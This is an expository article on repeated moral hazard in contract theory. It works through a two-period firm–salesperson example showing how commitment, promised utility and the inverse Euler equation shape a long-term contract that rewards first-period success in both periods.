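# Repeated moral hazard with commitment: how a first-period contract shapes the second-period incentive problem

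## What is repeated moral hazard, and what does it mean to commit?

Repeated moral hazard is a problem in contract theory in which a principal, who offers the contract and pays, hires an agent to work for more than one period. The agent's effort makes good results more likely, but the principal sees only the results, so pay can depend only on them. Pay that rises with success gives the agent a reason to work, but it also exposes her to the risk of failing through bad luck, and she wants compensation for that risk. With a second period, the contract can also make second-period pay depend on the first-period result. Whether that helps depends on commitment, meaning which promises about the second period will still hold when it comes.

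A firm hires a salesperson for two years. Each year she either works her territory hard or coasts, and she either lands a large order or does not. Hard work improves the odds, but a diligent seller can still lose a customer to a budget cut, and an idle one can happen to answer the right call. The firm sees only the orders. Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, find the same kind of relationship between managers and owners, doctors and patients, and lawyers and clients.

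At the start of their treatment in *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) explain that hidden effort does harm only if the two parties want different things and luck affects the result. A salesperson who cared about the firm's profit exactly as the firm does would need no incentive. If hard work always produced an order and slacking never did, the firm could infer her effort from the result and pay her for it. The firm here knows the salesperson's talent and tastes but not how hard she works. Adverse selection is a separate problem, in which the firm doesn't know a trait that the agent knew she had before signing.

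The firm makes one offer, which the salesperson accepts or rejects. This assumption gives the firm, as principal, all the bargaining power, and Salanie (2005) concedes in *The Economics of Contracts* that real negotiations are more complicated. The assumption is less restrictive than it seems, because any efficient contract makes one party as well off as possible while holding the other at a given level of utility. Giving the salesperson more bargaining power would therefore mostly raise the level the firm has to meet.

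### The one-period problem

An agent who is paid t gets utility u(t) if she does not work and u(t) − ψ if she does, where ψ is her disutility of effort. The probability of success is π1 if she works and π0 if she does not, with π1 > π0 and Δπ = π1 − π0. If she turns down the contract, she takes her outside option, which gives her utility 0.

The agent is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a certain sum to a gamble with the same average. Each extra unit of money adds less to her utility u than the one before. Let h be the inverse of u, so that h(u) is the amount of money needed to give her utility u. Each extra unit of utility then costs more money than the one before, so h is convex. The whole cost of hidden effort comes from this convexity, because delivering utility unevenly, a lot after one result and little after another, costs more on average than delivering the same average utility for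 certain.

The firm now chooses two numbers, the utility from pay after success, u_S, and the utility from pay after failure, u_F. They have to meet two conditions. The incentive constraint is that she prefers working to shirking:

π1·u_S + (1−π1)·u_F − ψ ≥ π0·u_S + (1−π0)·u_F

Collecting terms reduces this to u_S − u_F ≥ ψ/Δπ. Success must beat failure by at least the cost of effort divided by the difference that effort makes to the odds. The participation constraint is that she does at least as well with the contract as without it:

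π1·u_S + (1−π1)·u_F − ψ ≥ 0

Laffont and Martimort point out that when the problem is written in utilities instead of money, both constraints are linear and only the firm's cost is curved, so the first-order conditions are enough to find the best contract. In money, the incentive constraint has the curved function u on both sides, and the first-order conditions might not be enough.

At the cheapest contract both constraints hold with equality. Suppose the participation constraint had slack. The firm could then lower u_S and u_F by the same small amount. The gap between them would stay as it was, so she would still work, and the firm would pay less whatever happened. Suppose instead that the gap were wider than incentives require. The firm could narrow it while keeping the average the same. She would be no worse off and would still work, and because h is convex the narrower spread would cost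 less. So the average utility from pay equals ψ, the gap equals ψ/Δπ, and two equations give two unknowns:

u_S = ψ + (1−π1)ψ/Δπ

u_F = ψ − π1ψ/Δπ

If the firm could see effort and a court could verify it, the contract would require effort and pay a flat wage of h(ψ), just enough to compensate the agent for working. When effort is hidden, the agent's average utility from the wage is still ψ, but it is higher after one outcome than the other, so the firm must pay more on average. The extra pay only compensates the agent for this risk, and her expected utility net of effort is 0 in both cases.

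### The running example

One set of numbers will serve throughout, a case of the quadratic example that Laffont and Martimort use. Success has probability 3/4 with effort and 1/4 without, so Δπ is 1/2. Effort costs 1 unit of utility. The cost of giving the agent utility u is

h(u) = u + u²/4

which corresponds to the utility function u(t) = 2(√(1+t) − 1). The convexity is easy to see in the figures. Raising her utility from 0 to 1 costs 1.25 in money, and raising it from 1 to 2 costs a further 1.75.

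Utility must be 2 units higher after success than after failure (1 divided by 1/2), and it must average 1. It is therefore 1.5 after success and −0.5 after failure.

| Result | Probability with effort | Utility from pay | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 3/4 | 1.5 | 2.0625 |
| Failure | 1/4 | −0.5 | −0.4375 |
| Average | | 1 | 1.4375 |

If the firm could see effort, it could pay a flat wage at a cost of h(1) = 1.25. The difference, 0.1875, is what the firm pays for making the agent bear risk. The negative entry after failure is a fine. The model allows this for now, but a floor on pay would rule it out and change the problem.

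The price of risk has a formula of its own. For the general quadratic case h(u) = u + ru²/2, where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk when utility is near zero (here r is 1/2), Laffont and Martimort derive

price of risk = rψ²π1(1−π1) / (2Δπ²)

The price of risk is inversely proportional to the square of Δπ, so a result that depends only weakly on effort is very expensive to build incentives on. Suppose a salesperson who coasts lands the order half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Δπ falls from 1/2 to 1/4, the required gap doubles to 4, and the price of risk rises from 0.1875 to 0.75. The price rises only because coasting is harder to tell apart from working, since the value of the order and the difficulty of the work haven't changed.

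That variation also reaches the limit of the formula for h. The utilities become 2 after success and −2 after failure, but the slope of h is 1 + u/2, which is positive only for u above −2. Below −2, the formula implies that the firm pays more to make the agent worse off. The original utilities of 1.5 and −0.5 are within the valid range, but any other contract built on the example must also keep utilities above −2. The quadratic form keeps the arithmetic simple and is a good approximation when utilities are close to zero.

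The firm may also stop asking for effort when it cannot observe it. Without effort, the firm pays nothing and sells with probability 1/4. Effort raises expected revenue by half the value of an order. If that gain is above 1.4375, the firm wants effort whether or not it can observe it. If the gain is between 1.25 and 1.4375, the firm wants effort only if it can observe it. Below 1.25, it never wants effort.

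### Two periods with nothing between them but the contract

Now let the firm hire the salesperson for two years. The firm offers a contract covering both, and she accepts or refuses. If she accepts, she chooses her first-year effort, the first result comes in, and the firm pays her for that year. Knowing the first result, she chooses her second-year effort. Then the second result comes in and the firm pays her again. The contract lists six payments: two for the first year, one for each possible result, and four for the second year, one for each combination of first and second results. Her utility is the sum over both years of her utility from pay minus her cost of effort. The general model discounts the second year, but the running example does not.

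In *Module 9*, lecture notes on the model, Georgiadis rules out any technological link between the periods and any change in the agent's preferences. The only remaining link is that the principal can use second-period pay to reward first-period effort. For the salesperson, this means that a year of hard work doesn't leave her with a list of warm customers, and the firm learns nothing about her odds next year from a lost order. Few sales jobs are like that, but the assumption isolates the effect of the contract. Any tie between first-year results and second-year pay must come from the firm's choice and cannot reflect skill or accumulated goodwill. The assumption also avoids adding hidden knowledge to the problem of hidden effort. Salanie observes that if this year's effort changed next year's odds, the agent would enter the second year with private information, because only she would know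 how hard she had worked.

Georgiadis also bars the agent from saving and borrowing. She spends each year's pay in that year, so the firm controls what she consumes as well as what she earns. Hart and Holmstrom thought this a serious restriction because real employees can clearly save. Much of what follows depends on it.

As a last simplification, Laffont and Martimort assume that effort is so valuable that the principal wants it in both periods, whatever happened in the first. The principal's only remaining decision is how to get that effort at the lowest cost.

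Around 1980, before economists studied the two-period problem, Roy Radner and Ariel Rubinstein each showed that the efficiency loss from hidden effort can disappear when a relationship lasts forever and the parties do not discount the future. As Hart and Holmstrom note, those papers identified contracts that achieve this but did not solve for the best contract in general. Lambert (1983), in *Long-Term Contracts and Moral Hazard*, characterised the optimal long-term contract for a simple class of multiperiod problems. William Rogerson's *Repeated Moral Hazard* followed in *Econometrica* in January 1985. Nieken and Schmitz (2011), who later studied the question in a laboratory experiment, call Rogerson's paper pioneering. Lambert and Rogerson both asked whether a contract should treat independent periods independently, which is still how the two-period question is posed. Both concluded that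 it should not, and in their contracts later pay depends on early results.

### Who is bound, and for how long

That answer assumes that a promise about the second year still holds when that year arrives. By then the first year's effort is in the past, and either party may prefer not to honour the contract. Most of what follows concerns three arrangements.

Under *full commitment*, the contract binds both parties for both years, and they cannot change it, even by agreement. The salesperson decides once, at the start, whether the two years as a whole beat her outside option. After that she stays, even if a bad first year makes the second year worth less to her than leaving. The contract therefore has to satisfy a single participation constraint covering both years. To enforce this, a court would have to punish a breach by either side heavily enough to deter it, and something would also have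 to stop the two from agreeing to cancel the contract.

The second requirement is harder to meet. Salanie notes that contract law does not stop two willing parties from rewriting their agreement, and that a clause making them pay an outsider a penalty for doing so is little help, because they can bribe the outsider to waive it. On this view, full commitment is realistic only where renegotiating is costly or a rigid policy prevents it. A large employer with a fixed pay scale might qualify. Whether the parties would want to rewrite the contract depends on when they get the chance.

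*One-sided commitment* binds the firm for both years but lets the salesperson leave after the first. The contract must be worth signing at the outset, and after each possible first-year result, the remainder must be worth at least as much to her as her outside option, or she will leave. A court can enforce the firm's commitment if it will order an employer to pay what it promised, even though it will not order an employee to keep working. A firm that hires often may also keep its promises because future recruits would hear if it broke them. One-sided commitment is the more natural case for ordinary employment, and Laffont and Martimort themselves call it a "rather strong assumption" that the agent must stay when staying is worse than leaving.

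A *spot contract* covers one year and promises nothing beyond it. When the year ends, the firm makes a new offer, which the salesperson can refuse. This type of contract needs the least from a court, which only has to check the year's payment against the year's result.

Salanie instead distinguishes four degrees of commitment, from strongest to weakest. The first is the full commitment described above. Under long-term commitment, neither party can break the contract alone, but both can agree to replace it. Under short-term commitment, contracts expire before the relationship ends. Under no commitment, either party can leave at any time. This scale sorts contracts by how long they last and whether the parties can revise them. It has no separate category for contracts that only one party is free to leave.

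All of these arrangements depend on a court or a reputation to enforce the contract at no cost. Hart and Holmstrom complained that such theories divide a contract's terms into those that nobody can enforce and those that anybody can enforce at no cost. In the two-year example, effort is in the first group and all six payments are in the second. Real contracts are mostly simpler than the ones these models recommend, which suggests that enforcing a complicated schedule costs something.

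Under spot contracting, nothing links the two years and no promise is outstanding, so the firm faces the same problem each January and offers the same contract, which pays 2.0625 for success and fines 0.4375 for failure. This costs the firm an average of 1.4375 a year, or 2.875 over two years. If the firm could see effort, it would pay 1.25 a year, or 2.5 in total. A long-term contract that uses the first year's result to set second-year pay can therefore save the firm at most 0.375, and only by reducing what it pays the agent for bearing risk.

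## How does a promise made in the first period change the second-period problem?

Under full commitment, the firm enters the second year bound by the pay it promised the salesperson at the start. The easiest way to find the best contract is to work backwards, as Laffont and Martimort do. They take the first year's result as known, find the cheapest way to run the second year, and then turn to the first year.

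### What remains of the old contract

When the second year begins, the first year's effort is behind her. She has no savings, and her chances of landing an order are the same whatever happened before. The old contract now matters to her only through the utility she can expect from it in the second year, after subtracting the cost of that year's effort. This number is the promised utility, U. If u_S and u_F now stand for her utility from second-year pay after success and failure in that year, then

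U = π1·u_S + (1−π1)·u_F − ψ

The contract can promise one U after a first-year success and a different U after a first-year failure.

Different pay schemes can keep the same promise. In the running example, the one-period contract, with utilities of 1.5 and −0.5, keeps a promise of 0 and makes the worker work, at an average cost of 1.4375. Utilities of 1.75 and −1.25 do the same at an average cost of 1.672. Both schemes are worth 0 to her, so the firm's choice between them for the second year changes neither her first-year effort nor her willingness to sign. The firm should therefore keep every promise in the cheapest way it can.

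*A Continuous-Time Version of the Principal–Agent Problem* (Sannikov, 2008) gives the same argument for a relationship without a fixed end. *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987) had already shown that the agent's expected future utility can summarize the whole history of results, which matters much more when that history is long.

The single number U is enough only if the agent carries nothing else into the second year that the firm cannot see. If she can save secretly, as Sannikov points out, her first-year decision to save depends on how her prospects would change with the amount saved, which U does not capture. U would also not be enough if first-year effort changed the second-year odds, but the model assumes it does not.

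### Solving the second year

The firm wants to keep the promise and still get effort, at the lowest average pay. It chooses u_S and u_F to minimise π1·h(u_S) + (1−π1)·h(u_F), subject to

u_S − u_F ≥ ψ/Δπ

π1·u_S + (1−π1)·u_F − ψ ≥ U

The first line is the incentive constraint from the one-period problem. The second is that problem's participation constraint with U in place of 0. QuantEcon's *Repeated Moral Hazard*, an online lecture with code for computing such contracts, calls this the promise-keeping constraint.

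Strictly, the firm must deliver exactly U. If it gave her more than it had promised after a bad first year, it would soften the penalty that was supposed to make her work in that year. The inequality is harmless because extra utility costs money and the firm never wants to give it. Both constraints therefore hold with equality, for the same reasons as in the one-period problem, and the solution is

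u_S = ψ + U + (1−π1)ψ/Δπ

u_F = ψ + U − π1ψ/Δπ

These are the one-period utilities with U added to each. The average cost of keeping the promise while still getting effort is

C(U) = π1·h(ψ + U + (1−π1)ψ/Δπ) + (1−π1)·h(ψ + U − π1ψ/Δπ)

In the running example, the utilities are 1.5 + U and −0.5 + U, and the cost simplifies to C(U) = 1.4375 + 1.5U + U²/4. Both utilities must exceed −2, so U must exceed −1.5.

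The table covers three promises. The first and last are those the best long-term contract makes after a first-year failure and a first-year success.

| | U = −0.75 | U = 0 | U = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility from pay after success | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Utility from pay after failure | −1.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Pay after success | 0.891 | 2.0625 | 2.516 |
| Pay after failure | −0.859 | −0.4375 | −0.234 |
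| Gap in pay | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.75 |
| Average pay with effort, C(U) | 0.453 | 1.4375 | 1.828 |
| Flat pay without effort, h(U) | −0.609 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Price of effort, C(U) − h(U) | 1.0625 | 1.4375 | 1.5625 |

The gap in utility between success and failure is 2 in every column, because the promise changes neither the cost of effort nor its effect on the odds of success. The gap in pay grows with the promise. A better-paid salesperson gets less utility from each extra unit of money, so the firm needs a larger pay gap to create the same utility gap. To make her work, it needs a pay gap of 1.75 after a promise of −0.75 and 2.75 after a promise of 0.25.

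### The price of effort

C(U) includes both the cost of keeping the promise and the cost of inducing effort. If the firm asked for no work, it could keep its promise with a flat payment of h(U). (After a promise of −0.75 this payment is negative, so the salesperson would pay the firm 0.609, which she would do only because the contract binds her.) The difference C(U) − h(U) is what the firm pays for effort itself. In the running example it equals 1.4375 + U/2, so second-period effort costs the firm more after a generous promise than after a harsh one.

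This price has two parts. The firm has to compensate her for the effort, which would cost h(U+ψ) − h(U) even if it could watch her work. It also has to compensate her for bearing risk, which costs C(U) − h(U+ψ).

| | U = −0.75 | U = 0 | U = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for effort | 0.875 | 1.25 | 1.375 |
| Price of risk | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Price of effort | 1.0625 | 1.4375 | 1.5625 |

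The entire change comes from the first part. Effort always lowers her utility by one unit, but the firm must pay her more to make up for it when she is already well off. Economists call this an income effect, and in this example it does not depend on effort being hidden.

### How much of this is general?

The cost of a promise rises with its size for any risk-averse agent. One more unit of promised utility raises both u_S and u_F by one unit, so it costs

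C′(U) = π1·h′(u_S) + (1−π1)·h′(u_F)

where h′ is the cost of a little more utility. This is positive because utility costs money. It grows with U because h is convex, so C is convex too.

Because the firm's second-year cost is convex in the promise, varying the promise raises the average cost. Suppose the firm promises the worker 0.25 after a first-year success and −0.75 after a failure. If she works in the first year, the average promise is 0. The second year then costs 1.484 on average, against 1.4375 if the firm promises 0 in both cases and so leaves the two years unlinked. The firm spends this extra 0.047 in the second year to reward first-year results, and has to recover it in the first year.

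The price of risk, however, is constant only because h is quadratic. Most people mind a given gamble less when they are richer, which lowers the price. But when the agent is better off, it also takes a larger gamble in money to create the same gap in utility, which raises the price.

*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) derives how the price of risk changes with wealth for a standard family of utility functions, in which the marginal utility of wealth W is W^(−γ) and a higher γ means more risk aversion. A unit of utility then costs about W^γ in money, so the pay gap grows with W^γ and its variance with W^(2γ). The price of risk is roughly proportional to this variance times the agent's risk aversion, γ/W, so it grows with W^(2γ−1). At γ = 1/2, which is the square-root utility used in the running example, the exponent is zero because the rise in variance and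 the fall in risk aversion cancel, and the price of risk does not change with wealth. With logarithmic utility, where γ = 1, the price of risk rises in proportion to wealth. When γ is below 1/2, it falls as wealth rises.

A more generous promise could in principle make effort cheaper to induce, if the fall in the price of risk outweighed the rise in compensation for effort. Thiele and Wambach (1999), in *Wealth effects in the principal agent model*, found that a principal earns less from a richer agent if the agent's absolute prudence (−u‴/u″) is below three times her absolute risk aversion (−u″/u′). Prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about future income makes a person want to save. The same algebra applies to promises, because an agent promised U is exactly as well off as one who has wealth h(U) and does no work. Under this condition, therefore, a more generous promise makes effort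 more expensive to induce.

Chade and Vera de Serio give a shorter proof in *Efectos de cambios en la riqueza del agente sobre la ganancia esperada*. They assume that h′ is convex. When u is smooth enough, this matches the earlier condition, except that it also allows prudence to be exactly three times risk aversion. If h′ is convex, its average over success and failure is at least its value at the average utility, U + ψ, which is higher than h′(U). A larger promise therefore adds more to C(U) than to h(U), and the price of effort rises. In the running example h′ is a straight line, so prudence is exactly three times risk aversion, the most the condition allows.

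Beyond that boundary the result can fail. Chade and Vera de Serio give an example in which utility is income to the power 2/3, and effort lowers utility by one unit but raises the chance of success only from 1/4 to 1/3. The price of effort is about 8.66 at a promise of 3, falls to 8.13 at a promise of 6, and rises to 8.51 at a promise of 12. Because effort changes the chance of success so little, the agent has to bear a lot of risk, and as the promise first rises, the drop in her risk aversion outweighs the other effects. *Wealth effects and agency costs* (2014) shows that the prudence condition cannot be relaxed if the principal is to prefer the poorer agent for every job, however noisy the results.

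This argument assumes that effort is unpleasant in a way that money does not change. If effort instead costs the agent money, as when the salesperson pays her own travel expenses, the compensation for effort is the same sum however rich she is. If her utility is also exponential, so that her dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth either, a larger promise raises every payment by the same amount and doesn't change the cost of inducing effort. Sannikov mentions this case as one with no income effect. For most jobs, it seems better to assume that tiredness and boredom do not have a fixed price in money, but the effect of a promise on later effort depends on this assumption.

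### When effort is no longer worth buying

The value of effort to the firm does not depend on what it has promised. If an order is worth 3, effort is worth half of that, 1.5. After a promise of 0, getting her to exert effort costs the firm 1.4375, so the firm gains by asking for it. After a promise of 0.25, the cost rises to 1.5625, and the firm would do better to pay her a flat 0.266 and not ask for effort. The cost of effort equals its value at a promise of 0.125. If the firm could see her effort, it would keep asking for it up to a promise of 0.5, since it would not have to pay her for bearing risk.

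A harsh promise lowers the price of effort. If an order is worth only 2.4, effort is worth 1.2, so a firm using spot contracts would not pay 1.4375 for it. After a promise of −0.75, the price falls to 1.0625, and effort becomes worth buying.

Sannikov finds the upper limit in a model where the agent can vary effort continuously and the relationship has no fixed end. Once the firm owes the agent enough, it retires her on constant pay, because the money needed to compensate her for effort grows without limit as she gets richer, while the value of what she produces does not. *When to Fire a CEO* (2005) describes a similar ending, in which a run of good results makes the agent too expensive to motivate and forces her out. In Clementi, Cooley and Di Giannatale (2010), an investor holds a stake in an entrepreneur's firm, and the firm eventually shrinks because the entrepreneur costs more to motivate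 as she gets richer.

Possamaï and Touzi (2020), in *Is there a Golden Parachute in Sannikov's principal-agent problem?*, found gaps in Sannikov's proof that a high promise leads to retirement, and showed that it does so only under particular conditions. The agent never retires, for instance, if the first small amount of effort is almost no burden to her, because the firm can then always gain by asking for a little. The salesperson can only work or coast, so the firm cannot ask her for a little effort, and a high enough promise always stops her working.

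The firm's option to give up on effort also makes its cost of promises non-convex. While the firm still wants effort, a slightly larger promise costs it 1.5 + U/2 per unit. Once it gives up on effort, this falls to 1 + U/2, because she no longer needs compensation for working. The cost of a further increase therefore drops suddenly at the promise where effort stops. A firm near that point could save money by choosing at random between a smaller promise with effort and a larger one without. QuantEcon allows for such lotteries when computing contracts, since problems of this kind are often not convex. Laffont and Martimort avoid the problem by assuming that effort is extremely valuable. In the running example, this requires an order to be worth comfortably more than 3.125, the value at which effort just breaks even after a promise of 0.25.

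## Why does the best long-term contract pay for a first-period success twice?

When the firm writes the two-year contract, it chooses first-year pay and its promises about the second year together. It can reward a first-year success with immediate pay, a better second year, or both. The best contract uses both because each extra unit of utility within a year costs the firm more than the one before. A large reward in one year therefore costs more than the same reward spread over two.

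### Splitting a reward between two years

From here on, u_S and u_F are the salesperson's utilities from first-year pay after a success and a failure, and U_S and U_F are the promises that go with them. Both parties multiply second-year amounts by a discount factor δ, which is 1 in the running example and less than 1 if they care less about later years. In deciding whether to work in the first year, she compares everything that follows a success with everything that follows a failure. The first-year incentive constraint is therefore

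(u_S + δU_S) − (u_F + δU_F) ≥ ψ/Δπ

and the participation constraint, which covers both years at once, is

π1·(u_S + δU_S) + (1−π1)·(u_F + δU_F) − ψ ≥ 0

The cost of second-year effort does not appear, because the promises are already net of it.

These are the one-period constraints, except that the total u + δU replaces the utility from pay. Both hold with equality, for the same reasons as before, so they determine the two totals. In the running example, her total must be 1.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure, as in the one-period contract. The firm can choose only how to split each total between the two years.

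After a first-year success, two separate spot contracts give her 1.5 units of utility in the first year and promise 0 for the second. The marginal cost of utility is h′(u) = 1 + u/2 in the first year and C′(U) = 1.5 + U/2 in the second, so under these contracts it is 1.75 in the first year and 1.5 in the second. The firm can therefore save money by giving her a little less utility now and promising a little more for the second year. It should keep doing this until the two marginal costs are equal, which happens when u_S = U_S + 1. Since u_S and U_S must add up to 1.5, u_S is 1.25 and U_S is 0.25.

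After a failure the mismatch is larger and runs the other way. The spot contracts give her −0.5 now, where utility costs only 0.75 per unit, while a cut in the promise would save 1.5. The firm should soften the first-year penalty and take the rest out of the second year. The costs are equal when u_F is 0.25 and U_F is −0.75. (A promise of −0.75 is worse than her outside option, so she would leave at this point if the contract did not bind her.)

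### Rogerson's argument

The same equality of costs holds for any risk-averse agent whose utility from pay is separate from her cost of effort. Rogerson's paper relies on a short argument for this, which Georgiadis sets out. The argument starts from a contract assumed to be the best and changes it slightly.

Let u_SS and u_SF be her utilities from second-year pay when a first-year success is followed by a success or a failure. Suppose the firm lowers u_S by a small amount δε, raises both u_SS and u_SF by ε, and leaves the payments that follow a first-year failure unchanged.

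None of the constraints notices the difference:

- In the second year, u_SS and u_SF have risen by the same amount, so the gap between them is the same and she still prefers to work.
- In the first year, she loses δε at once and gains ε later, which is worth δε to her now. Her total after a success is the same, so her reason to work in the first year is the same.
- When she decides whether to sign, the contract as a whole is worth what it was worth before.

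The firm's costs, however, do change. It saves δε·h′(u_S) in the first year. In the second it spends, after discounting, δε times the average of h′(u_SS) and h′(u_SF). If the saving is larger than the expense, the original contract was not the cheapest. If the expense is larger, the firm can make the opposite change, with ε negative, and save money that way. So under the best contract the two are equal:

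h′(u_S) = π1·h′(u_SS) + (1−π1)·h′(u_SF)

The same holds after a first-year failure, with u_F, u_FS and u_FF.

Because h is the inverse of u, h′ is the reciprocal of u′, the extra utility from one more unit of money. If another unit of money gives her half a unit of utility, a unit of utility costs two units of money. Writing t₁ for first-year pay and t₂ for second-year pay, the condition is

1/u′(t₁) = expected value of 1/u′(t₂), given the first-year result

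Economists call this the inverse Euler equation. The ordinary Euler equation, which describes a person who can save freely, has u′ where this one has 1/u′. The two differ whenever second-year pay is uncertain, and under this contract the agent would then like to save part of her first-year pay.

In the running example, after a first-year success, an extra unit of utility for the agent costs 1 + 1.25/2 = 1.625 in the first year. In the second year it costs 1.875 if she succeeds again and 0.875 if she fails, so the expected cost is 3/4 × 1.875 + 1/4 × 0.875 = 1.625, the same as in the first year. After a first-year failure, the first-year cost and the expected second-year cost are both 1.125.

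*Notes on Inverse Euler equation and Savings Distortions*, from a course in public economics, gives a slightly different equation for when the firm's interest rate does not match the agent's impatience. If the agent discounts the future by β and one unit saved today becomes R tomorrow, the right-hand side is divided by βR. When R is high, the firm prefers to pay later, so it pays more of each reward in the second year.

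### Why the contract must have memory

If the firm wants effort in the first year, the best contract must have memory, meaning that second-year pay depends on the first-year result. If second-year pay depended only on the second-year result, the right-hand side of the inverse Euler equation would be the same after a first-year success and a first-year failure. The left-hand side would then have to be the same too, so first-year pay would be the same after both results. The salesperson would gain nothing in either year from a first-year success, so she would make no effort in the first year.

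The equation also implies that the firm promises more after a success than after a failure. If it did not, a unit of promised utility would cost the firm no more after a success. By the inverse Euler equation, the same would be true of a unit of first-year utility, so u_S could not exceed u_F. Her total utility would then be no higher after a success than after a failure, which would violate the first-year incentive constraint. U_S must therefore exceed U_F, and by the same equation u_S must exceed u_F. Georgiadis uses the same reasoning for a relationship that never ends.

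Under this contract, two salespeople with identical second-year results can be paid differently that year because part of the reward or penalty for their first-year results is deferred. This doesn't depend on the firm learning anything about either of them.

### How the discount factor shares out the incentive

For quadratic costs, h(u) = u + ru²/2, the derivative h′(u) = 1 + ru is linear, so the average of h′ equals h′ at the average. The inverse Euler equation therefore sets first-year utility from pay equal to average second-year utility from pay, given the first result. Since the promise is that average minus the cost of effort, U_S = u_S − ψ and U_F = u_F − ψ.

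Putting these into the first-year incentive constraint gives (1+δ)(u_S − u_F) = ψ/Δπ. The participation constraint gives an average first-year utility of ψ. Solving the two,

u_S = ψ + (1−π1)ψ / [(1+δ)Δπ]

u_F = ψ − π1ψ / [(1+δ)Δπ]

The second-year utilities add the usual one-period reward or penalty to whichever of these applies:

u_SS = u_S + (1−π1)ψ/Δπ  and  u_SF = u_S − π1ψ/Δπ

u_FS = u_F + (1−π1)ψ/Δπ  and  u_FF = u_F − π1ψ/Δπ

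The first-year utility gap between success and failure is 1/(1+δ) times the gap in a spot contract. A first-year success raises the agent's utility by g that year and by g again the next, which is worth g + δg when she chooses her first-year effort. This total must equal ψ/Δπ, so g is ψ/Δπ divided by 1+δ. If neither party discounts, the first-year gap is half the spot gap. If both ignore the second year, δ is 0 and first-year pay is the same as in a spot contract. The second-year gap does not shrink, because there is no third year over which to spread the reward.

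None of the six formulas contains r, the degree of risk aversion. It determines how much money the firm needs to deliver each utility, but it doesn't change the best split between the two years. Both this result and the exact equality of g in the two years depend on the quadratic form. With other utility functions, the firm still spreads the reward over both years, but the proportions depend on how the cost of utility rises.

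### The contract in numbers

The table gives the whole contract for each pair of results, next to what two spot contracts would pay.

| Results | Probability | First-year utility | Second-year utility | First-year pay | Second-year pay | Total pay | Total under two spot contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 9/16 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.641 | 2.516 | 4.156 | 4.125 |
| Success, failure | 3/16 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.641 | −0.234 | 1.406 | 1.625 |
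| Failure, success | 3/16 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.266 | 0.891 | 1.156 | 1.625 |
| Failure, failure | 1/16 | 0.25 | −1.25 | 0.266 | −0.859 | −0.594 | −0.875 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 | 1.297 | 1.484 | 2.781 | 2.875 |

The long-term contract costs the firm 2.78125 on average, compared with 2.875 for two spot contracts and 2.5 if the firm could see effort. Varying the promises costs the firm 0.047 more in the second year, but the firm pays 0.141 less in the first because the gap in utility is only half as wide as under a spot contract. The net saving is 0.094.

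Her total utility from pay over the two years is 3 after two successes, 1 after one success in either order, and −1 after two failures. Two spot contracts give her the same totals. The long-term contract therefore rewards and punishes her just as much, and the firm's whole saving comes from timing. This holds for any risk-averse agent in the model, because the constraints determine the totals whatever the shape of h.

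The long-term contract saves the firm money over spot contracts only when one year goes well and the other badly. In that case, spot contracts give her a utility of 1.5 in one year and −0.5 in the other, which is an expensive way to deliver a total of 1 because it is so uneven. The long-term contract brings the two years closer together. After two successes or two failures, spot contracts give her the same utility in both years, and the long-term contract costs more because it makes them unequal. The firm cannot know in the first year whether the second will go well, so it can only set first-year utility equal to the average of the second-year utilities that may follow.

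The order of outcomes also affects the firm's cost. A success followed by a failure costs it 1.406, while a failure followed by a success costs 1.156, although she values the two sequences equally. In the first case, her second-year utility starts from a high level and the failure lowers it to −0.25. In the second, it starts from a low level and the success raises it to 0.75, which is closer to her first-year utility.

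The cost of risk rises with the square of the gap, so when the firm halves the first-year gap, that year's cost falls by three quarters, from 0.1875 to 0.047. Adding the extra 0.047 in the second year brings the total cost of first-year incentives to 0.094, half of what it was before. Second-year incentives still cost 0.1875.

Under spot contracts, the firm loses 0.375 because it cannot see effort. Commitment recovers 0.094 of that, or a quarter. In the quadratic case with two periods, the share recovered is δ/(1+δ)², whatever the probability of success, the cost of effort or the degree of risk aversion. This share is largest when δ is 1, so commitment can recover at most a quarter of the loss. The gain is modest because commitment helps with only the first of the two incentive problems.

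### Does pay rise over time?

Average pay rises from 1.297 in the first year to 1.484 in the second, but it does not rise in every such contract. *Repeated Moral Hazard with Persistence* (Mukoyama and Şahin, 2004) restates another of Rogerson's results, that whether expected pay rises or falls depends only on the curvature of the utility function.

With the square-root utility of the running example, 1/u′ is √(1+t), which rises more slowly at higher pay. Uncertain pay therefore has a lower average 1/u′ than certain pay with the same average. After the first result, she knows her first-year pay but not her second-year pay, so her second-year pay must be higher on average for the inverse Euler equation to hold. In the example, it is higher by 0.1875 after either first-year result, which is the second year's price of risk.

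With logarithmic utility, 1/u′ is proportional to pay, and expected second-year pay equals first-year pay. If marginal utility is W^(−γ) with γ > 1, the agent is more risk-averse than with logarithmic utility, 1/u′ gets steeper as pay rises, and expected pay falls in the second year. Whether wages rise, stay flat or fall over time is therefore no evidence of whether an employer uses this kind of contract.

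### What Lambert and Rogerson each proved

Lambert solved for the payments in the best contract and so showed that it has memory. *Income Smoothing as Rational Equilibrium Behavior?* (2017) restates the two-period version of his model. In it, the principal does not mind risk, the agent's utility adds up over time, the agent can neither save nor borrow, and both sides commit fully. Effort can take any value in a range, whereas the salesperson can only work or coast.

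Lambert also assumed that the first-order approach is valid. This approach replaces the full incentive constraint, that the agent likes her intended effort at least as much as any other, with the weaker condition that a slight change in effort would not help her. It makes the problem easier to solve, but it can give a wrong answer if the agent would gain from a large change. Under these assumptions, the best payments satisfy

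1/u′(t₁) = μ + λ₁·L(x₁)

1/u′(t₂) = μ + λ₁·L(x₁) + λ₂·L(x₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two years' results, and L(x) is the proportional change in the probability of result x when the agent works slightly harder. L is positive for results that suggest hard work, negative for results that suggest slacking, and zero on average. μ is the firm's cost of making the agent one unit better off overall. λ₁ and λ₂ reflect how hard it is to motivate her in each year, and λ₂ can vary with the first result.

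The contract pays for the first result twice in the sense that the term for that result appears in full in both lines. Since L(x₂) averages zero, the second line equals the first on average, which is the inverse Euler equation again.

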